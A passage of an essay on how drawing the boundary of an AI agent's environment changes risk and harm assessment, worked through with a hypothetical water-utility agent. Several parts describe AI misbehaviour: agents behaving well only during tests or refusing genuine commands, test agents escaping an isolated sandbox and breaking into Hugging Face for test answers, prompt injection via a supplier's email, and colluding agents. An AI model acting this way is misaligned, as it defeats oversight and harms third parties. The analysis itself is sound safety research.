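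Operating time is another limit. An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so its software may summarise earlier text to make room, and the summary can omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions, but found no benchmark that tests for this, and none that systematically measures how safety declines over extended use. The water agent might obey its dosing limits throughout a week of tests but stop obeying them in the third week of service.

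The sandbox's most basic omission is the people outside the software. When an agent marks an inspection as complete in a test copy of the records, no crew skips a pump as a result. Because the sandbox ends at the database, the test uses the narrowest definition of the environment, even if the definition in the written assessment is broader. The designers could add a simulated crew, pump and river, but they would first have to decide that these belonged in the test.

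Hsu and colleagues describe an unavoidable trade-off between testing an agent in the institution's own environment, which is closer to real use, and testing it in a shared reference environment, which differs from every real deployment but makes results easier to compare across institutions. They want each result to be reported with an account of how closely the test matched the agent's real tools, data, access and failure conditions. The Forum recommends moving from a sandbox to closely monitored use before full deployment. For the water agent, that could mean several months, including at least one storm, in which it proposes doses that nobody applies.

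### Conditions that nobody can list in advance

Critics can object that listing permitted operating conditions works for cars but not for general-purpose agents. A car's operating conditions are things engineers can measure, such as roads, speeds and weather. A general-purpose agent accepts any request that can be expressed in words, its tools may change between sessions, and its users find new purposes for it after the assessment is finished. Any list of conditions will therefore be either too short to cover what people do with the agent or so broad that it excludes nothing.

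Khlaaf responds that each application should be assessed separately, just as aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design under particular requirements. Khlaaf argues that insisting on evaluating a general model for every conceivable task before assessing it for any would be as unproductive as asking regulators to approve vehicles in general. More recent work also focuses on individual applications. Hsu and colleagues attach their claim to a deployment, not to a model or product, and the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook that shares its main title with the earlier white paper, turns company policy into an operational mandate for each deployment.

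This reply is convincing for the water utility. The utility only needs to know how the model handles sensor readings, maintenance records, and chemical orders and doses, and it can forbid all other uses. If it can't say what the agent is for, it has a good reason not to connect the agent to a waterworks.

The reply still leaves each assessment large. Khlaaf asks assessors to go through all the categories and subcategories and consider how they interact. Even with the application fixed, choosing one sample entry under each of the other four headings gives more than 30,000 combinations. Assessors will inevitably skip most of them, and the reply gives no rule for choosing which to skip.

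It also assumes that somebody is responsible for assessing each application. A bank has a risk department to do this, but a person who asks a personal assistant to book a holiday, dispute a bill and look up a drug dose has used it for three applications without assessing any of them. The developer could assess the most common uses and block some of the others, but this only partly answers the objection, because the agent is useful precisely for tasks that nobody listed.

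A duty to stop outside the domain would fill this gap if agents could be relied on to notice the boundary. Software can enforce some boundaries without the agent's help. For example, it can withhold the tool for setting a dose, and a flow meter can trigger a handover at night. Other boundaries require judgement, such as whether a customer's report of an unusual smell indicates a situation that the utility never assessed. The agent then has to judge correctly where there is least evidence about its judgement. Hsu and colleagues propose testing cases near and beyond the boundary, which would help with the kinds of situation that the testers anticipated.

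They concede part of the objection when they discuss platforms on which employees build their own agents. At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents, and the payments company Stripe has a platform that connects an agent to more than a thousand skills and tools. A single profile for such a platform would be too broad to be useful, so they propose a ceiling instead. The platform's software makes certain actions unavailable to every agent, and each agent gets its own profile within those limits. A ceiling is the best available answer for general-purpose agents because it requires listing the forbidden actions and available tools, but not every task. It limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't show that the agent does any particular job well.

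The ceiling also addresses a fault in assessing applications one at a time. Hsu and colleagues point out that a single compromised tool or overly broad permissions could affect every agent on a platform at once without appearing in any agent's individual profile. The same could happen across organisations that share only a model. Suppose a thousand utilities each assess their own dosing agent, and an update makes all the agents misread cloudy water in the same way. Each assessment could correctly describe the consequences at one utility, but none would cover the failure happening at all thousand at once.

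## The environment in system-level hazard analysis

Safety engineers have long known that parts that pass their own tests can still cause an accident together. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) explains accidents as failures to control a whole system, which can happen even when nothing breaks. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such failures in advance, requires a system boundary that separates what the analyst examines from what the analyst takes as given.

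In STPA, the environment is everything outside this boundary, rather than everything outside the agent. Widening the analysis therefore shrinks the environment instead of enlarging it. For example, if the analyst extends the boundary to include the water agent's operator, the operator becomes part of the system instead of the environment.

### STPA step by step

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts with losses, which can involve anything stakeholders value and find unacceptable to lose. Its examples include injury, pollution, and a damaged reputation. The water utility might list customer illness, harm to river life, and repair costs.

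The next step is to draw the boundary. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", but they advise including the parts that designers can at least partly control. The engineers of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material. They can't control the wind, and they may not be able to move the nearest city. The release is therefore the hazard, which Leveson and Thomas define as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of conditions in the environment. Leveson's short version is

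hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ loss.

Under this definition, a loss can occur outside the system boundary. For example, a utility can treat the river as part of the environment and still list dead fish as a loss. The boundary limits which states count as hazards, and therefore which problems the analyst asks somebody to fix.

The analyst then draws a control structure, a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what feedback they receive. Control here requires authority, not just influence. The water agent has no authority over the operator, so its dosing proposal is closer to feedback, and the operator's acceptance is the control action. If the operator accepts every proposal unread, the diagram will show the operator in control even though the agent effectively is. This usually has little effect on the analysis, because a later step covers bad feedback as well as bad instructions.

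The analyst considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. The operator could fail to raise the chlorine dose when a storm clouds the river, raise it when the water is clear, raise it too late, or keep it high for too long. Leveson and Thomas say these four types are provably complete, but their claim covers only types of action. If the analyst leaves a controller out of the diagram, the analysis will not examine that controller's actions.

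The last step is to trace causes. The operator may have a false belief about the water, lack a reading, or give the right instruction to a pump that doesn't respond. Such causes are easier to trace through engineered parts than through a trained model. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps for controllers that have learned their behaviour by trial and error.

STPA is a worst-case method, so an analyst may not cross an unsafe action off the list just because there is a safeguard, which might fail. A separate chlorine cut-off would lower the calculated frequency of an overdose in a probabilistic analysis, but in STPA the action that causes the overdose stays on the list. STPA produces design requirements rather than probabilities.

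### The water agent with two boundaries

If the utility's software team draws the boundary around the agent, its tools and the databases it writes to, the hazards are states of the software: an inspection entry that contradicts the crew's report, an order that exceeds what the tanks can hold, a proposed dose outside the permitted range, or a dosing proposal changed by text in a supplier's email.

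This boundary has advantages. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) combines STPA, which identifies hazards, with rules about which information may flow from one tool to another. Such a rule could keep the supplier's email away from the dosing proposals altogether, which is better than a filter that only usually catches malicious text.

The software team doesn't have to ignore the maintenance crew either. Because a hazard only needs to cause a loss in the worst case, the team can assume that the crew will believe a false entry and that the pump will fail. But the team will miss hazards that arise while the software is working correctly. If a second team draws the boundary around the whole utility, with its staff and suppliers, it can also find these:

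| Hazard | Unsafe control action | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Water leaves the works with too much chlorine | Operator accepts a dose that would be right if the reading were true | The sensor has drifted, and the operator has no hand-held test |
| A pump runs past its inspection date | Manager sends no crew, although the agent has listed the inspection as due | Manager believes that the agent books the crew |
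| The works doses with a chemical of the wrong strength | Supplier delivers a weaker solution than the agent ordered | The delivery note goes to the accounts office, not the control room |
| Customers drink contaminated water without a warning | Manager does not pass on a bad laboratory result | The laboratory reports to only one person |
| Nobody can dose the water by hand when the agent stops | Manager schedules no practice | The agent has been reliable for years |

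In every row, the software could pass all its tests. Most of the remedies, such as a hand-held test or a laboratory that reports to two people, are also outside the software.

Leveson also uses an automatic door to show that some hazards can't be identified by studying a component alone. The obvious hazard is that the door closes on someone. In a building, it could also trap people during a fire, so a designer might make it open on request. On a moving train, a door that opens on request could kill a passenger.

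### An outbreak at a real water utility

In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from manure on a farm into a shallow well at Walkerton, a Canadian town of 4,800 people. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill. The utility's foreman had skipped the required chlorine measurements at the well, and staff had long made false entries in the daily operating sheets. On 17 May, a laboratory told the manager that samples contained *E. coli*. When health officials asked him about the water, he did not tell them, and they assured the public it was safe.

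If the analysis covers only the people who ran the wells, the case is one of negligence and dishonesty. Government representatives told the inquiry that the utility and its manager were solely responsible. Leveson's control structure also includes the laboratory, the health unit, the provincial ministries and the federal government, which exposes several other weaknesses. Nobody had a plan to protect the wells from farm runoff. The manager and foreman held certificates based only on experience and did not understand how dangerous the bacteria were. The health unit believed it was receiving reports of bad test results, but the laboratory's warning had gone to the manager. Residents had pressed the utility to use less chlorine because they disliked the taste.

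A false entry by the water agent could fit the same pattern. But Leveson had the benefit of hindsight. After an accident, investigators know which connections mattered, whereas a utility that has just bought an agent has to consider all of them.

### Two studies of loss of control

STPA is well suited to analysing loss of control, in which people become unable to direct, correct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) uses it to build a table of possible causes. The paper models a human who controls a process containing an AI, and identifies problems in each part of the control loop. The human may act too slowly, misjudge what the AI can do, or refuse to switch it off because the business depends on it. The AI may behave well only during tests, or reject a genuine command by claiming that the human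 is an impostor.

Barrett and colleagues then applied the table to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an agent to look for bomb threats in chats, and found that many of the rows were relevant. The table is a good source of prompts, but one invented case worked through by its creators is weak evidence that it helps analysts find more than another method would, and they did not compare it with any.

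Their scope is also narrow, since they leave out management and regulation, interactions between separate AI systems, groups of agents within one process, malicious people, and every arrangement in which AI assists or replaces the human controller. The last exclusion rules out the water agent's dosing altogether, because the agent currently assists the person who controls the water and would replace that person if the utility let it set the dose. Regulation still appears as a cause, since a company may have no safety limits to enforce if regulators have set none. An analyst using the table could therefore learn that limits are missing, but would need a wider analysis to work out how to get them.

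In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) drew the boundary around an entire company that develops AI. In their scenario, the company uses its own agent to write code. They reconstructed the company's safeguards from public documents and applied three methods: STPA; a related method for early designs, which checks whether a published plan assigns a controller and feedback to each action; and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident.

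The check of published plans produced about 50 items. The public documents name someone who can expand the agent's use, but nobody who can reduce it and nobody responsible for reporting incidents or for pausing and restricting the agent. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have filled these roles without saying so.

STPA drew attention to delays in stopping the agent. An order to stop it is unsafe if it arrives after the harm. The order may be late because the warning was slow to reach anyone or because the company's decision procedure was slow.

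FRAM showed how good safeguards could weaken without anyone breaking a rule. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, and reviewers have more code to check every month. Each change may be sensible, but they all respond to the same pressures, so several safeguards weaken together. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation alongside its code and check only whether the two agree.

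Testing the model alone would reveal none of this, which is a good argument for the wider boundary. But these are hypotheses about a generic company, and Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a real one. They also accept that other analysts could draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

They count only losses to the developer's stakeholders, such as stolen intellectual property or loss of control over the company's code. They class deaths and the loss of control over critical infrastructure as losses to society, and argue that including these would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. STPA doesn't require this restriction. Leveson and Thomas allow losses to any stakeholder, including losses in parts of the environment that the designers don't control. An analysis could therefore draw the system boundary around what the company controls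 and still count losses outside it. A company needs to know whether a delay in stopping an agent could lead to deaths or only to lost code before it decides how fast it must be able to stop one.

### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, applies similar ideas to testing generative AI and proposes three layers of evaluation. The capability layer covers what the system and its components do in isolation. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment. A capability test of the water agent could measure how often it proposes the right dose for a set of readings. A human interaction test could measure how many bad proposals the operators catch, and a systemic impact evaluation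 would examine how the water affects the town and the river.

Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most were at the capability layer. This is partly because societies and ecosystems are noisy and complicated, and some effects can't be measured until people are using a system. For example, a developer can measure a model's energy use in advance, but the harm to the natural environment depends on the local electricity grid and where the data centre gets its cooling water.

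The three layers give evaluators a reason to look beyond the model, and evaluators can work on all three at once. But the layers have no outer limit, so someone still has to decide how much of the river or the economy to include.

### A factor for people and organisations

Flehmig and colleagues tried to include people and organisations in the risk calculation. They reviewed risk standards, textbooks and research on AI, and found no formula with an explicit term for how well people, organisation and technology fit together. They therefore proposed a factor between 0 and 2. It combines how clearly the technology communicates its task and limits, how competent the operators are and how appropriately they trust the technology, and how good the organisation's training and safety culture are.

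Flehmig and colleagues illustrated it with a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI predicts whether leaking gas will exceed its flammability limit within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. They compared a basic design with one that also monitors the AI and checks its input data. The extra safeguards look better in the usual calculation because they make missed predictions rarer. But they also make the operators' work more complex, Flehmig and colleagues point out, and could raise the overall risk if training doesn't keep up.

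Suppose the safeguards cut the expected harm by 40% but raise the factor from 1 to 1.8. The new risk is

0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08

times the old one, so the safeguards have made things slightly worse. These numbers are invented, because Flehmig and colleagues made only a qualitative comparison, which they say does not validate the factor.

Multiplying by the factor could also count the same weakness twice. If confused operators are less likely to respond correctly, an analyst can include this in the likelihood of each scenario, and the factor would then count it again. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the ordinary formula can capture such effects but worry that analysts will neglect them. Their factor may therefore be more useful as a reminder to check the likelihoods than as a number.

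### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a sequence of events will end in disaster. They can often start from known failure rates for pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable rates for most of the ways AI could cause harm, and engineers can't divide a language model into parts whose failures they understand.

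In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), assessors look for hazards by examining the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its means of interacting with its surroundings, and the areas where harm could occur. They imagine each one at its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed. They consider harm from competence as well as from mistakes, since an agent can carry out a dangerous plan very well.

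Assessors then trace pathways forward from the system to harm, and backward from possible harms to the system. The pathways can extend to society and the biosphere. Finally, assessors estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the assumptions behind each estimate. A software workbook combines the results into a report card.

Wisakanto and colleagues designed their method partly in response to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They worry that people who write safety cases may choose a convenient context that is narrower than the one the AI will operate in. Their method favours breadth over depth, and they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

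Answers about long pathways can be very mediocre. Suppose the water agent records a false inspection between 0.1 and 1 times a year. The pump then fails with a probability of 0.01 to 0.1, and the failure sends harmful water into the river with a probability of 0.1 to 1. The yearly frequency of harm lies between

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 and 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.1,

or between once in ten thousand years and once in ten. Three bands that are each a factor of 10 wide produce a range that is a factor of 1,000 wide. If a regulator tolerates one such event in a thousand years, the estimate can't determine whether the agent is acceptable, although it does identify what the utility needs to measure.

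Carlucci and colleagues reject numerical estimates for loss of control because there is no established way to break it into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how models tend to behave are immature. Their objection is strong for catastrophes but much weaker for skipped inspections, which a utility can count.

### How wide to draw the boundary

Leveson argues for a wide boundary mainly on practical grounds. Spacecraft designers may have to make expensive compromises to remove a hazard that a change to the launch site or procedure would remove more easily. Similarly, a software team could spend months teaching the water agent to detect false inspection reports when the utility could put a tag on each pump for the crew to scan.

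A wide boundary also creates more work. The agent can edit records, place orders and propose doses, and checking each of these three actions against STPA's four types of unsafe action gives 12 combinations to examine. Adding an operator, a manager, a maintenance crew, a laboratory and a supplier, with three actions each, raises the number to 72 before anybody looks for causes. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, extended the method with a way of prioritising its results because there were so many. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about ten broad hazards, but this shortens only the early part of the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model suggest possible causes, which speeds up listing the causes but not checking them.

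There is also less evidence about the parts of the system further from the software. A utility can test its agent thousands of times and its operators in dozens of drills, but it may see only one serious failure by a supplier in ten years.

The most serious drawback of a wide boundary is that nobody may be able to act on the findings. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI, gives the example of a company repairing a roof, which can put up safety fences there but not on the neighbour's house. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) limit their guidance to agents that a single organisation configures and deploys, and leave agents from separate organisations to later work. They warn that individually safe agents may be unsafe together, for instance because they reinforce each other's errors. But their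 boundary would include all of the utility's agents and exclude the supplier's, so it would miss the loop in which early orders and delayed deliveries make each other worse.

Leveson proposes dividing the responsibility. The designers of a chemical plant should prevent toxic releases, while local government controls building nearby and prepares for evacuations. An authority above both can analyse the larger system and set requirements for each. At Walkerton, the provincial environment ministry could have required laboratories to send bad results to the health unit as well as the utility. It is less clear who could set such requirements for a utility's agent, a supplier's agent and the company that trained the model behind both.

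Even without such an authority, the utility can analyse what it controls, keep harm to the river on its list of losses, and write down what it relies on others to do. Leveson expects a chemical plant's designers to give emergency planners the information they need. The utility could likewise tell its supplier that the agent assumes every delivery has the strength ordered, so that the supplier can correct the assumption if it is wrong.

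## Which losses count as harm

Once the utility has put the river on its list of losses, it still has to decide how much damage to the river counts and whose other losses to include. Published lists of AI harms differ widely on both points. Some of these differences are easy to miss because writers on agents use "environmental risk" to mean either that something in an agent's surroundings may attack the agent or that the agent may damage its surroundings.

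### Attacks from the environment and damage to it

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers both the harm an environment can do to an agent and the harm an agent can do to its environment. Under "malicious environments against benign agents", it lists poisoned memories, corrupted knowledge bases and tools that contain hidden instructions. Under the reverse heading, it lists leaks of confidential data, disrupted services, errors that an agent plants in shared resources such as Wikipedia, and physical damage. In one example, false memories about pests lead a farming agent to spread too much pesticide.

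The pesticide example involves both dangers, one after the other. An assessor who stopped at the false memory would record a corrupted agent but miss the pesticide's harm to the soil, the insects and perhaps a neighbour's well. Kong and colleagues give more attention to protecting the agent. Their defences for an agent's interactions with its environment mainly address poisoned memories, documents and tools. For damage by compromised agents, they refer readers back to their defences for communication between agents.

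*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts threats to agents by whether they come from flaws in the agent, outside attackers, or the agent's interaction with tools, people and other agents. Its 17 families include indirect prompt injection, tool-calling failures and social engineering, but none covers damage to outsiders. If a supplier's email altered the water agent's next dosing proposal and too much chlorine reached the river, an analyst could file the incident under indirect prompt injection, and nothing in the classification would prompt them to record any harm to fish.

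Xu and colleagues also consider outsiders elsewhere in the survey, where they discuss discriminatory behaviour and the use of agents in cyberattacks. Their classification helps identify how an agent might fail, but a utility that adopted it as its entire risk register would need to add a column for losses.

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) divides the effects of agents that do scientific research among the natural environment, human health and the "socioeconomic environment". Effects on the natural environment include pollution, ecological disruption, and the energy and waste that the agents produce. Health includes the mental health of people who read inaccurate scientific content. The socioeconomic effects are lost jobs and unequal access to scientific advances. The paper also mentions an agent that manages water resources but fails to account for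 changes in rainfall, demand or climate. These headings would give an analyst a place to record fish deaths, but they don't help to rank those deaths against lost jobs.

Benchmarks also cover attacks on the agent more often than harm the agent causes. In 13 of the 40 safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, the pressure on the agent comes from its environment, such as malicious text in a web page. Only the three household benchmarks mainly test what the agent does to its surroundings. These counts overstate the gap somewhat, because benchmarks in other categories can also measure losses to outsiders. ColludeBench, which Li and colleagues class under multi-agent risks, tests for secret cooperation between agents in markets and similar settings. When the agents colluded, consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay, fell from 79.3 to zero.

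### Three meanings of "ecosystem"

In ecology, an ecosystem is a community of living things and its surroundings. Kong and colleagues use "AI ecosystem" for the agents, companies and communication standards that make up a market. Li and colleagues' "environment and ecosystem risks" include malicious plug-ins that get into an agent's tools, so a category that seems to be about damage to the surroundings contains attacks on the agent.

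The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word more broadly. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework separates harm to people, harm to an organisation and "harm to an ecosystem". The last covers interconnected elements and resources, including the global financial system, supply chains, natural resources and the planet.

If a consultant rates the water agent's "ecosystem risk" as low, a software engineer could take this to mean that the agent's plug-ins are trustworthy, an economist that chlorine deliveries to other towns are secure, and an ecologist that the fish are safe. NIST's grouping makes sense because damage can spread through a financial system or a food web in ways that are hard to see from one organisation. But a single rating for the whole group would not show whether the consultant had considered the river. Rating the natural environment, supply chains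 and software separately is safer.

### Serious incidents in European law

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to at least one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
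- serious harm to property or the environment

"The environment" here means the natural environment. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not have happened in that form without it. The malfunction can still be the cause when a human decision comes between it and the harm. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly caused the harm to the patient. Similarly, damage to the river can count even though an operator enters the dose that the water agent proposes. However, the draft excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors, and the agent's provider might argue that approving an absurd dose was such an error.

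The draft judges the seriousness of damage by more than its monetary value. For property, it recommends considering whether the damage is permanent, affects people's livelihoods or spreads to surrounding areas, and whether the property has cultural or historical significance. The repair cost or loss of value should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but this is not decisive. For the natural environment, the criteria are the place's prior condition and how long-lasting, extensive and reversible the damage is.

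The reporting deadline can depend on which category of harm an incident is placed in. The provider has 15 days to report serious harm to the natural environment but only two days to report an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission treats contamination of water, soil or air as a sign that a disruption is irreversible. That sign works poorly for chlorine, because it can disappear from a river long before the fish return.

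In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the definition of a serious incident but narrowed the term "safety component", which helps to determine which AI systems are high-risk. A component now qualifies only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of "persons or property", or if its failure endangers them. For example, a utility might use AI to remove chlorine from the water it flushes into a stream, solely to protect the fish. If this system is not high-risk on some other ground, its provider would have no duty to report a failure under Article 73, even one that seriously harmed the natural environment.

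These duties do not apply yet. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the rules for uses the Act lists as high-risk apply from 2 December 2027. The bank still describes the reporting guidance as a draft.

The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which the Commission quotes in its draft, lists similar harms to the AI Act's but sets a lower threshold. Any injury to health or disruption of critical infrastructure counts. The OECD also includes breaches of labour and intellectual property rights, and it adds harm to "communities" to harm to property and the environment. If residents stopped trusting their tap water after a series of bad doses, the OECD's definition could cover the harm to the town, but the AI Act's does not obviously cover it. The OECD calls an event that could have caused harm an "AI hazard". Its separate definition of a serious AI incident has a threshold close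 to the AI Act's.

### Catastrophe thresholds

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines an AI model partly by its ability to influence "physical or virtual environments", a phrase also used in the AI Act. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is far narrower. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, the threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Damage to a river therefore counts only if it is also damage to property.

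An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 casualties, or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The later wording halves the casualty threshold but seems to make purely financial losses, such as a season's lost tourism income, harder to include.

The model must also have done one of several listed things. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists them as helping to create or release weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. An update that made 40 utilities' agents misread cloudy water would probably not qualify, however large the losses.

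An incident in July 2026 showed how much can fall below such thresholds. OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that state law may not have required OpenAI to report this. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, at least bodily injury. The fourth requires the model to have deceived its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

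Hugging Face suffered a loss, but not of a kind or size that clearly counted as harm. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable under the AI Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

Arnold and Llerena would require a report when the information is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. This is a better rule for reports, because a near miss that causes little loss can reveal more than an accident that causes a large one. Defenders of high thresholds can reply that regulators would receive too many trivial reports, and the Commission gives a similar reason for reading the AI Act's fundamental-rights category narrowly. These thresholds determine what a company must tell a government, but a company that also used them to decide which losses to assess would ignore most of the harm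 it was likely to do.

Developers' own thresholds are higher still. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, gave similar figures as examples of a catastrophe and covered only devastation that a model causes directly. Such thresholds help a developer decide which capabilities need its strongest safeguards. They don't help assess the risk of a dosing agent, and under them the loss of a species counts only to the extent that it can be priced.

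Some rules err in the opposite direction by counting small losses, but only the company's own. The European Union's *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024) applies to cloud providers and similar digital businesses. One of its several tests for a significant incident is a direct financial loss to the business of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. For a business with a turnover of €2 million, a loss of just over €100,000 is enough. This test does not count customers' losses, even if they total €10 million.

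| List | Natural environment | Economic loss | Social harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, serious incident | Yes, if serious | Serious property damage, disrupted infrastructure | Breaches of fundamental-rights law |
| OECD, AI incident | Yes | Property damage, disrupted infrastructure | Communities, human and labour rights |
| NIST, 2023 | Yes | Organisations, the financial system, supply chains | Discrimination, democratic participation, access to education |
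| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Only as property | Property, over $1 billion in one incident | No, beyond deaths and injuries |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Only as economic damage | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No, beyond deaths and injuries |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Only as part of wider devastation | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | No, beyond deaths |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | Lost jobs | Unequal access to scientific advances |

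### What the water agent costs, and to whom

The effect of these choices is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the utility's analysts identify three things that could go wrong, with the following invented figures:

- The agent corrupts the maintenance records 0.20 times a year, or once in five years. Each time, the utility spends $50,000 on putting them right.
- A wrong dose goes into the river 0.01 times a year, or once in a hundred years. It costs the utility $200,000 and does $5 million of ecological damage.
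- A faulty update disables the dosing agents at 40 utilities 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. It costs this utility $1 million and the rest of the region $300 million.

The expected yearly loss is the sum of each frequency multiplied by its loss:

E = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃

The frequencies stay the same throughout. Only the losses counted change.

| Event | Utility only | Utility and river | Utility, river and region |
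|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted records | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Wrong dose in the river | $2,000 | $52,000 | $52,000 |
| Faulty update | $1,000 | $1,000 | $301,000 |
| Total | $13,000 | $63,000 | $363,000 |

The total grows by a factor of 28 as more losses are included, and the largest risk changes at each step. If the utility counted only its own losses, it would concentrate on the records, which account for 77% of the total. The wrong dose accounts for 83% when losses to the river are included, and the faulty update becomes the largest risk when the region's losses are added.

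Suppose the utility can buy a dose limiter that prevents the release into the river for $20,000 a year. The limiter saves only $2,000 a year if we count just the utility's losses, but $52,000 if damage to the river also counts, so it is worth buying only in the second case.

The utility could reply that it has a duty to its customers and can't spend their money on every harm that somebody else might suffer. The reply has some force, but it depends on who pays for the river. If a court would make the utility pay a share q of the ecological damage, the limiter pays for itself when

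0.01 × ($200,000 + q × $5,000,000) ≥ $20,000,

which is true when q is at least 0.36. A liability law that charged the utility for a little over a third of the damage would therefore make even a purely self-interested utility buy the limiter.

Including the region doesn't increase the limiter's savings, but it suggests better uses for the next $20,000. A measure that made the faulty update 7% less likely would save about $21,000 a year. The utility probably can't do this alone because another company writes the update, but it could ask that company to try each update at one utility before sending it to the other 39.

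The legal lists would cover yet another set of events. The corrupted records are the largest risk in the utility's own accounting, but they would be unlikely to count as a serious incident under the AI Act if staff could rebuild them. The wrong dose probably would count if the damage to the river was extensive and lasting, and the faulty update might count as a disruption of critical infrastructure. None of the three would meet SB 53's threshold on the figures given.

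### What averages and money values hide

The faulty update costs an average of $301,000 a year, but over 30 years there is a 97% chance that it never happens and a 3% chance that it happens at least once, costing $301 million each time. Corrupted records would have the same average cost if they occurred six times a year. The region could budget for the corrupted records, but the update could close businesses and leave towns without safe water at the same time. The utility should therefore follow Kaplan and Garrick in reporting each scenario as well as the total.

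Averages also make the ranking look more certain than it is. No records cover 40 utilities for a thousand years, so the estimated frequency of the faulty update is little better than a guess. If the true frequency were ten times lower, the update would contribute only $30,100 a year and the wrong dose would again be the largest risk.

Adding up several organisations' averages can create a further error. If each of the 40 utilities correctly reported the update's full effect on the region, a regulator who added up the reports would get $12 million a year, although the risk costs the region only about $300,000 a year. If each utility reported only its own loss, the total would be $40,000 and would omit most of the harm. To avoid both errors, somebody has to assess the shared event once for the whole region.

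A loss stated in money doesn't show who bears it or whether they can recover. A loss of $300 million could mean $100 for each of three million people, or $1 million for each of 300 small firms, many of which would close. Ecological damage valued at $5 million could be a fish kill from which the river recovers in two years, or the permanent loss of a rare mussel. The European Commission's tests would distinguish these two cases, because they include how long the damage lasts and whether it is reversible.

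Another problem with a dollar threshold is that the result depends on how people divide up events. Two hundred separate releases that each did $5 million of damage would cost $1 billion in total, but none would come close to SB 53's threshold on its own.

The utility can avoid some of these problems by recording each loss in its own units. For the wrong dose, it could list the cost to itself, the length of river affected, the species killed, the expected time to recovery and the number of people who fell ill. It could also list losses that have no sensible price, such as a breach of somebody's rights.

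The utility has to decide whether to buy the limiter even if some people refuse to put any price on the river, and its decision implies a price whether or not anyone writes it down. The limiter costs $20,000 a year, so preventing one release in a hundred years costs $2 million. A utility that declines to buy it because of its cost values the ecological damage from a release at less than $1.8 million.

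## How scope changes the assessed harm to ecosystems

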